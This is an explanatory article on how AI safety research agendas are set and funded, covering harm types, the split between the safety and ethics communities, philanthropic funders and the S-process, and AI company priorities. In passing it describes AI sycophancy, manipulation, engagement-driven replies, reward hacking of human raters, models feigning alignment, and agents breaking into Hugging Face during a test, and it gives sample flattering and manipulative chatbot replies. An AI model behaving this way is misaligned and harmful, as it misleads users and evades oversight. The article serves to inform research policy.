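# How AI safety research agendas are set, funded and prioritised across kinds of harm

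## The kinds of harm and the people who choose what to study

Research on harm from artificial intelligence (AI) covers problems ranging from hiring software that discriminates against some applicants to the possibility that people lose control of a very capable system. A research agenda is the set of problems that a researcher, laboratory or funder has chosen to work on, in some order of priority. No single body sets the agenda for the whole field. Charitable funders, AI companies, governments and universities each set part of it, and their decisions together determine how effort is divided among different harms. Researchers disagree about whether this division is a good one, including for harms that arise in ordinary conversations with chatbots.

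### How training shapes a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word across a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by people and by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

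The score used for that rating is the reward signal. There are usually several, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights shape how the finished chatbot behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of its GPT-4o model. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began withdrawing the update within days.

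Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Some companies write those aims down. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values the company wants its chatbot Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. Even so, "alignment" can mean different things. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that a person's goals, preferences and interests can differ, so a system that fits one of them may not fit the others. For example, someone may want praise but benefit more from criticism.

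### One business plan, four replies

Suppose a user wants to put $40,000 of savings into a houseplant subscription service and shows the plan to a chatbot. The plan assumes that one in three people who see an advertisement will subscribe. Suppose also that the chatbot calls this forecast far too high when asked about it in neutral terms. A good reply would tell the user that the forecast is too high, and perhaps suggest a cheap trial first.

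Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users in ways that sacrifice truth or the users' interests. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic praise ("This is a terrific plan") from sycophantic agreement ("Your forecast looks realistic"). Sycophantic agreement occurs when the model agrees with a user's false claim. The researchers count a case only if the model gives the true answer under a neutral prompt, because otherwise they could mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

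Other definitions are looser. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes the researcher Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as doing whatever makes you happy in the short term, regardless of the long-term consequences. That would cover a reply that contained no false statements but still encouraged the user in a decision that would lose the money. The definition that has since become popular, from Sharma and colleagues, covers responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of truthfulness.

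Manipulation is influencing people's beliefs or choices by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. A manipulative AI system might write, "You told me your family thinks you never finish anything. Sign the lease this week and prove them wrong." Persuasion can work by giving people reasons to weigh, but manipulation, according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), exploits weak points in how people judge, often covertly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also considers who gains, and singles out hidden influence that is likely to favour the AI, its designers or a third party.

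Covertness is hard to establish. Researchers could ask users whether they noticed the influence, but *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that users may misunderstand how a system works and that its designers may not fully understand it either.

The engagement-optimised reply is friendlier: "One number in here worries me, but let's save it for tomorrow. How did you come up with the name?" Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product so that people use it for longer or more often. Nothing in the reply is false, and the user may enjoy the conversation, but the reply delays the warning by a day so that the user will come back. Anthropic lists excessive engagement separately from sycophancy among the things Claude should avoid.

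The last reply comes from a commercially steered system: "Your forecast is too high. The best way to fix it is Planner Pro, at $30 a month." It is the only one of the four replies that is frank about the forecast. But it omits that the company running the chatbot also owns Planner Pro, and that a free spreadsheet would do the same job. Commercial harms arise from how a company earns money from AI, such as through covert advertising or steering users to its own products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a public commitment to optimise ChatGPT's responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. An outsider could not verify such a commitment from a single conversation.

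The four terms describe different features of a reply: how it relates to what the user wants to hear, how it influences them, which usage figure it raises, and the money behind it. One reply can therefore fit all four, as in "You're a born founder, your family is just jealous, and with Planner Pro we can keep talking all night." The harms can also share a cause. A reward signal that tracks approval or use could favour flattery, emotional pressure or cliffhangers without anyone at the company wanting them. When OpenAI trials new models on small groups of users, it looks at usage patterns as well as thumbs-up clicks, but checking a figure before launch is a weaker influence on a model than training it to raise that figure.

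Researchers have begun to test several of these behaviours together. *DarkBench* (2025), a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, includes prompts from lonely users who ask the chatbot for friendship, requests to name the best chatbot on the market, and messages that invite the chatbot to agree that the Earth is flat.

### Two senses of "AI safety"

AI safety in the narrow sense is research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI to prevent misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. In the broad sense, it is all research on preventing harm from AI, including bias, misinformation and harm to users. AI ethics is research on harms AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or extinction.

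All four replies to the business plan belong to AI safety in the broad sense, but the sycophantic one fits the narrow sense best. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) listed the risks studied in AI safety and in AI ethics. Sycophancy appears on the safety list, in a category for systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Emotional over-reliance on AI, which is closely related to the engagement problem, appears on the ethics list. Manipulation belongs partly to both fields. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* observed in 2024 that safety researchers were paying it increasing attention, with more advanced systems in mind.

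The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that people in the field often say they use the broad sense but act on the narrow one. One of their examples is Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field as the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future). They think the broad sense is better. A field's boundary affects which researchers work together, whom policymakers treat as experts and which projects get priority, so excluding bias or privacy could leave preventable harm in place.

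There is evidence that the boundary is looser than they suggest. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, found that safety research already addresses a wide range of risks throughout an AI system's life. But the review covered mainly peer-reviewed work, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the newest safety research often appears first in preprints and blog posts. The review could therefore easily make the field look broader than it is.

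Even the broad sense does not cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves exclude from it work on who may legitimately hold power over others through AI, and on justice for people a system has already harmed.

### How two communities formed

The narrow sense began in philosophy. Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human civilisation. The idea won support from effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money and time, and from longtermists, who give great weight to the far future.

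In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute then issued a request for proposals (a funder's public call for applications on topics it has chosen) and published a document on research priorities alongside it. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reports that 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, were to share about $7 million from Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The winning projects addressed several kinds of harm. One was on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values, another was on AI's economic effects, and a third was on human control of weapons.

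The technical agenda became more definite in 2016 with the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller (2025) recount in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that it translated the philosophers' worries into five engineering problems. These included reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers never wanted, and how people can supervise systems whose work they struggle to judge. A community grew up around such questions, partly outside universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions held it together and drew in students.

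AI ethics grew out of research on algorithms already in use. The workshop *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, held in 2014 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, addressed decisions about jobs, health care and policing. The organisers of that workshop series and related ones built a full conference, now called FAccT, which first met in New York in February 2018. The original press release, on the ACM FAccT website, lists 17 peer-reviewed papers and funders including the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook Research. A second conference, AIES, began the same year. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had opened in November 2017.

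The two communities clashed publicly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In an open letter published on 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter eventually drew over 30,000 signatures. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that the letter focused on hypothetical "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already occurring, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power.

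In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes later that year, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a July 2026 forum post with a dataset of 323 events.

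By then the two groups seldom worked together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how likely each side thinks uncontrollable AI is. They also find that both sides think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and that both support many of the same policies.

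### Where agendas get set

A doctoral student might want to know how often chatbots give replies like the manipulative one to the business plan, and how those replies affect the people who receive them. The project would depend on other people's decisions about staff, computing power, access to data, publication venues, official rules and money.

A student first needs a supervisor who accepts the topic. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about what keeps them from doing research with human participants. Several described advisers or institutions that discouraged it. One student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while keeping the look of an ordinary AI thesis.

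Computing power matters more than it used to. Less than a decade ago, an academic could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Companies now decide much of what large-scale computing is used for. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a team working on aligning superhuman systems, and in May 2024 it disbanded the team.

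Companies also hold the deployment data, which records how people use a released product and how it responds. The student could test for sycophantic agreement with invented prompts and an answer key. But they would want real conversations over weeks, or their own experiment with volunteers, to learn whether emotional pressure changed anyone's decision or whether a cliffhanger brought people back the next day.

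Researchers also have to consider where to publish. FAccT and AIES are the main venues for AI ethics, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. Reviewers at a technical conference might consider a study of chatbot users too soft, and one theorist told Bo and colleagues that work with human participants carried less prestige in their own community.

Laws and government testing programmes can give researchers a reason to take up a topic. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites the debates over the European Union's AI Act as a sign of regulators' interest in manipulation. Official rules also govern how researchers conduct studies. Risky studies are harder to run at many companies and non-profits because, unlike universities, they lack formal ethics review for experiments on people.

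Money affects what researchers can study. Respondents to the survey by Bo and colleagues rated lack of time as the greatest barrier to research with people (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by lack of funding (2.3), while worries about careers and publication rated much lower (about 1 each). One interviewee had a finished proposal for a study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another estimated that purely computational work costs under $1,000 a paper.

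## Philanthropic funders: how much they give and how they choose

Most charitable money for AI safety comes from a few very rich donors, through organisations that choose grants on their behalf. The fullest public tally is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a small funder that also runs a website where people post proposals for anyone to read and support. The bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, covers thirteen funders, which together have roughly 140 full-time staff working on AI safety. They gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

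Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

### Who gives what

The table gives Manifund's figures for eight of the thirteen.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | How firm the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 2025 comes from public grant lists that omit some grants; 2026 is Coefficient's forecast |
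| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2026 is Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 2026 is a target from a page that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 2026 is a ceiling and includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 2026 is a target; Astralis had raised over $60M by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Published totals, including some grants outside AI |
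| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected total for a first round with no published results yet |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2026 is Manifund's estimate |

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview mostly advises other donors, so the money it "moves" belongs to them. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also supports animal welfare. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia. SFF organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, runs a similar process for several donors. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

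Even the largest figure, Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient, is uncertain. Manifund added up two funds in Coefficient's database, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports a figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Using $351 million instead of $409 million would reduce Coefficient's share of the 2025 total only to 69%.

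The $1 billion figure for 2026 counts promised funding, some of which will take years to pay out, so it overstates how much research the money will support that year. It includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

Some money also appears twice in the thirteen-funder total. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and the bulletin counts those grants separately. Manifund thinks such repeats are too small to change the overall picture. More importantly, different funders can share a donor. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone's first round. Tallinn also funds both. The field's money is therefore more concentrated than the list of funders suggests.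 However, a researcher whom Coefficient turns down can still get Moskovitz's money through SFF, where other people judge the application.

Coefficient is so large that one of its decisions can outweigh those of all the other funders combined. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The other funders in Manifund's list gave about $157 million in total in 2025, excluding Astralis and one smaller fund, for which there are no 2025 figures.

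### Grants that staff go looking for

Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. A staff member forms a view about which problems matter and looks for a team that could work on them. The essay *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* calls this "active grantmaking". According to the essay, a grantmaker who finds no suitable team might write a plan for a new organisation and pitch it to possible founders, or persuade an existing grantee to start a new line of work.

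The grantmaker then investigates the proposal and recommends an amount. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. The process can be very quick. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, 12 days after the first conversation. The money is for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

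This suits a funder that thinks time is short, but it also gives the staff's interests and contacts a great deal of influence. The doctoral student who wants to study manipulative chatbots cannot simply send in a proposal. Someone at the funder would have to be looking for that kind of work already, or be open to persuasion.

Staff time limits how much a funder can do this way. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum comment that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back for a year or two. He added that the team had looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Both could be true, since grantmakers with little time to develop projects will probably see fewer good ones. As of September 2026, Coefficient still named staff time as its main constraint.

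Several of the other large funders also prefer to find grantees themselves. Macroscopic does not reply to most proposals, Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety work. According to Manifund, only two of the eight funders in the table, SFF and Lightcone Commons, were taking general applications in November 2026. Those two account for about 6% of the money the eight expect to give this year.

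### Requests for proposals

With a request for proposals (RFP), the funder still picks the topics, but strangers can apply.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited work on technical AI safety and set aside roughly $40 million over five months. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. Those invited to continue submitted a research plan, a timeline and a budget. A small grant might then need only a short video call, while a large one required more discussion. Staff hoped to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could fund anything from computing costs to a new research institute.

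Other funding calls are narrower. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), run with Macroscopic, offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others jointly offered up to $10 million in 2026 for research on the safety of interactions among many AI systems.

A request for proposals (RFP) can reach people whom the staff have never met, so it weakens the advantage of good connections. But it can also give the funder's list of topics more influence, because researchers who need money read the list and adjust their plans. The funder may therefore affect the work of many applicants it rejects.

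### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives other people a budget and lets them choose the grants. Manifund's regrantors decide independently, and a project can receive its money within days. SFF has a similar scheme, Speculation Grants, in which around 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 that they can spend without waiting for the fund's main round.

BlueDot does this on a larger scale, with smaller grants. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000 each, and it takes an average of five days to decide. In September, Coefficient transferred its programme for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot.

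Regranting spreads decisions among more people, who may know about projects that a central team would miss. Whether it also spreads money among more kinds of harm depends on how much those people's priorities differ. The forum post *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* shows how narrow one person's criteria can be. Its author thinks that unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, and therefore funds only work that might delay or avert it.

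### The S-process

SFF uses a more formal method, the S-process (short for "simulation process"). Several judges state how much they value each project, and software then uses their answers to divide the money.

Applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) automatically triggers a request for a Speculation Grant, and receiving one guarantees a place in the main round. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. The judges, whom SFF calls recommenders, then read the applications. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), they give each project a marginal utility function, which shows how much good they think each further dollar would do, given what the project already has. They discuss the projects and revise their numbers. Meanwhile, the funder gives each recommender a similar function, which shows how valuable the funder thinks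 it would be to let that person direct another dollar.

In a hypothetical example, a donor has $500,000 and two applications. One team wants to build a monitor that catches AI agents deceiving their operators. The other wants to measure how emotional pressure from chatbots affects lonely users. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each estimate what the first dollar to a project would be worth and how much funding it could receive before another dollar would be worth nothing. The value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line between those two points.

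| | Monitor | User study |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | starts at 10, reaches 0 at $500,000 | starts at 1, reaches 0 at $100,000 |
| Ben | starts at 4, reaches 0 at $400,000 | starts at 9, reaches 0 at $300,000 |

The donor trusts Ana somewhat more than Ben. The first dollar Ana directs is worth 10 to the donor, and the first dollar Ben directs is worth 7. Each $100,000 that either directs lowers the value of their next dollar by 2, so the value reaches 0 at $500,000 for Ana and $350,000 for Ben.

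In this example, the software now allocates the money in slices of $100,000, though the real software uses far smaller ones. Each slice goes to the recommender whose next dollar the donor values most, and that recommender's numbers then determine which project gets the slice.

| Slice | Donor's value for Ana | Donor's value for Ben | Who directs it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | Ana | Monitor |
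| 2 | 8 | 7 | Ana | Monitor |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | Ben | User study |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | Ana | Monitor |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Ben | User study |

The monitor gets $300,000 and the user study $200,000. In the third step, for example, the monitor already has $200,000, so Ben values its next dollar at 2 and the user study's next dollar at 9.

Ana and Ben do not need to use the same scale, because the software only compares Ana's values with each other, and multiplying them all by ten would not change the result. The donor's ratings of Ana and Ben do affect it. If the donor had relied on Ana alone, the monitor would have received the whole $500,000, since in her ratings even its last slice starts at 2 and the user study never gets above 1. The user study gets money because Ben is on the panel and the donor trusts him enough. A project can do well in this system with one enthusiastic supporter if the funder is willing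 to listen to that person.

SFF has added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which acts as an extra recommender with the average opinion of the others. This can help projects with broad support. In 2025, for example, the research organisation FAR AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 through the synthetic recommender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, instead got almost all of its $1.6 million from one group of three recommenders.

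The funder can still make final adjustments by hand. Each round of the S-process takes six to eight months. Manifund reports that Lightcone Commons, which copied most of the method, hopes to run a round every month.

### When the plan and the outcome differ

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its recommenders into three groups. Six are on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track look for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and three on the Fairness Track consider how AI can "empower the disempowered". SFF published a budget for each track before its 2026 round, but the outcomes differed greatly from these budgets, as they had the year before.

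| Recommenders | 2025 plan | 2025 outcome | 2026 plan | 2026 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12M | $15.0M | $10–20M | $13.5M |
| Freedom Track | $2–4M | $14.0M | $2–4M | $31.2M |
| Fairness Track | $2–4M | $1.8M | $2–4M | $8.0M |
| Synthetic Mean | none stated | $3.6M | none stated | $10.4M |
| Total | $10–20M | $34.3M | $14–28M | $63.1M |

Much of the growth in 2026 came from Moskovitz joining Tallinn in the main round, which Tallinn had funded alone in 2025. But Tallinn's part was $34.1 million, already above the top of the estimate. The second donor also does not explain why the Freedom Track directed nearly eight times its maximum budget while the Main Track stayed within its range.

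The tracks are groups of recommenders with no fixed budgets, and every recommender may support any eligible application. In 2025 the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $14 million, yet applications flagged for freedom alone received only $1.1 million from all recommenders combined. Another $10.7 million went to applications flagged for both freedom and fairness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.6 million came mostly from Freedom Track recommenders, although the institute is best known for warning about extinction. The $31 million in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of a new interest in freedom. It is better evidence that the two donors valued those three recommenders' judgement, or that the three saw more projects worth funding.

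The three recommenders for the 2025 Fairness Track, Bálint Gyevnár, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Irene Solaiman, directed 5% of the round's money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have compared the risks on the agendas of AI safety and AI ethics. Their track supplied all $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University, which might otherwise have received nothing. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit known for criticising products designed to capture attention, received $468,000, or 1.4% of the round. Most of this came from the Main Track and none from the Fairness Track. It was general support, so only some of it would have paid for work on chatbots.

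The 2026 round had other problems. In September the head of the company that runs the process said it had "created confusion and uncertainty", angered some evaluators and delayed decisions. Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not go forward. People also kept making important decisions outside the software. SFF asked an advisory panel of nine outside organisations about 30 to 35 disputed grants, and later had to correct messages that described the panel as able to veto them. In October it withdrew its support for one researcher because of public statements it found objectionable.

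### What the calls ask for

A funder's topic list is a fairly direct record of its priorities. The 2025 Open Philanthropy call lists 21 research areas in five groups:

- attacking and stress-testing AI systems
- sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims
- understanding what happens inside a model
- predicting a model's behaviour from basic principles
- other approaches, including new ideas for aligning superintelligence

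Staff marked eight areas as favourites and three as areas where they would set a high bar.

Sycophancy, manipulation and engagement optimisation appear in none of the 21 titles or summaries. The closest match is "Reward hacking of human oversight", about AI systems that trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores. A simple example would be a chatbot that praised the houseplant business to win a thumbs-up. Staff had marked this area neither as a favourite nor as one to avoid, so a good sycophancy project might have had a reasonable chance of funding.

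The other behaviours fit less well. Open Philanthropy was mainly worried about AI systems that pursue "goals that no one gave them", and told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to that concern. A chatbot that ends its replies with cliffhangers, or recommends its company's own spreadsheet software, may be doing exactly what the company wants. Someone could perhaps present a study of emotional pressure as a test of whether models deceive people, but this would change the study, because a researcher who cares about users would also want to know whether they spent more money or saw less of their friends.

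The list is an incomplete guide to Open Philanthropy's priorities. Staff expected to fund some work outside it and described it as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". They did not present it as a ranking of the most important problems. Open Philanthropy also had separate calls for AI governance and for better tests of what models can do. Still, favouring familiar areas can keep an agenda in place without anyone deciding against the alternatives. Grantmakers list the topics they understand, researchers apply to work on them, and the next grantmakers are then likely to come from among those researchers.

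Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September 2026, has a more explicit limit. It is a call for people to start new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to grow. Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or seem to be AI-generated. A group studying how an AI system might manipulate officials into giving up control would presumably get through, but a group measuring covert advertising in chatbots probably would not, unless it could explain how the advertising might contribute to a catastrophe.

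There is a reasonable case for such a filter. Coefficient Giving thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that too few people are preparing for it. It expects to turn down many good proposals to concentrate on those it considers most important. If it is right about the danger, spreading its money across every harm from AI would be a mistake. But Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of this money, so its choices about what to leave out have a large effect on the field, far larger than a small fund's would.

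Funders differ in which harms they cover. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026 with €50 million over three to seven years. Its topics include AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour, alongside loss of control and cybersecurity. Those effects could easily include emotional dependence on chatbots. But Manifund estimates that the fund will give about $10 million a year across all its topics, or roughly 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit.

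### Funders with wider aims

Some foundations focus on AI's effects on society. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years. Its priorities are democracy, education, work and the economy, culture, and security. That is about $100 million a year, a tenth of Coefficient's expected commitments for 2026, and it has to pay for campaigning and community projects as well as research. Manipulation and commercial harms clearly fall within the coalition's interests, but they have to compete for funding with job losses, schools and many other issues.

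The OpenAI Foundation also has broad aims. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Research on sycophancy, emotional dependence and engagement fits most obviously under the last of these, since young people may use chatbots for company and advice. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of recipients, so it is hard to judge how much of the money will go to work on young people.

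The OpenAI Foundation has been more open about a different programme. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 American non-profits that will share $50 million to explore how AI could help with community services, arts and local journalism. The foundation had committed another $50 million to the programme in 2025. Recipients can choose any company's products, or none. The programme's purpose is wider than preventing catastrophe, but its grants mostly help organisations use AI, and few are likely to produce studies of how chatbots harm people.

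The foundation also has an obvious conflict of interest because it owns part of OpenAI. A study showing that ChatGPT keeps teenagers talking for too long could reduce the value of that stake. The foundation might fund the study anyway, and perhaps has a stronger duty to do so than most funders. Outsiders could more easily assess whether the conflict affects its funding if they had a list of its grants and an account of who chose them.

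The size of these broader programmes could make research on user harms seem well funded when it isn't. A foundation that gives money "for AI and society" might be paying for job training, a museum project or an experiment on manipulation, and only the experiment would help the doctoral student. Coefficient's $1 billion could mislead in the same way, because much of it pays for training programmes, computing and salaries at organisations that do little research on any particular harm.

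### Money that depends on AI companies

Much of this money comes from successful technology investments, and a growing part depends on AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI hold shares that they may give away. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies went public. Berger compared this to four or five more Gates Foundations. The figure covers all causes, so AI safety would get only some of it.

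One of those listings, Anthropic's, took place in the autumn of 2026. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fortune reported in October in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...". Such pledges don't determine when the money will arrive or what it will fund. Coefficient says the amount and timing of new donations are unclear, but it is already preparing for them. It reasons that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same amount in two years.

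This growth could reverse. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI. One commenter, who had asked Claude and been given a 10% chance of such a crash, thought the true figure might be higher. These are guesses, but a 10% chance of losing much of the field's income would be serious for an organisation that has just tripled its staff.

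Another commenter suggested that a crash might mean AI progress had slowed, which would make safety funding less urgent. This argument is more convincing for research on future superintelligence than for research on chatbots that people already use. More than a billion people talk to chatbots, and they would not stop because share prices fell. A company short of revenue might try harder to sell advertising or keep its users online, just when donors had less to spend on studying the results.

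Dependence on AI fortunes could also affect what funders support. A donor who owns shares in an AI company has a financial reason to prefer research that makes its products safer and more useful over research that supports lawsuits or restrictions on how it earns money. The grant lists contain no good evidence that donors have acted on this motive. Tallinn's published priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, most of which would probably lower the value of AI companies.

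Coefficient has taken a step to reduce the problem. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity, and expects to do more of this. In October 2026 it announced that by default it and Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation) would give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Coefficient's grants for AI policy then cannot raise the value of shares that it holds. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

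This deals with one conflict of interest fairly well. It does not cover any shares in AI companies that the donors own personally, and the staff may still have friends and former colleagues at the companies. Astralis goes further in one respect by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. But if every funder did the same, the field would lose what may soon be its largest source of new money.

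## AI companies: internal priorities and influence on outside research

AI companies shape the research agenda even when they make no grants. They employ many AI safety researchers, own the computers those researchers need, and decide which of their results to publish.

### How a company chooses what to study

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to study chatbot replies that delay a warning so that the user will come back. The researcher needs colleagues, computing time and usage records, but other teams want the same resources for the next release. Managers can promise a share of these resources in advance, as OpenAI did in 2023 for its team researching the safety of superhuman systems, but they can also take it back.

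Accidents can change a company's budget faster than planning does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused some of its training for two weeks and moved safety and alignment research to more secure systems before other work. It also expanded its automated monitoring, which it estimated would need roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Harms that build up slowly across many users rarely produce a single event that forces this kind of decision.

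AI companies notice some harms from their products more easily than others. They respond within days to a visible fault, such as GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. A cliffhanger that keeps people using a product is harder to spot, because the extra use looks like customer satisfaction in the usage figures.

Laws may require a company to examine a risk, but legal exposure can also discourage research, because a study that finds harm leaves a record that a court or regulator could obtain. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) recounts four Meta employees' allegations to the US Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including about children using virtual-reality headsets, and that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's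 privacy.

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for these capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework.

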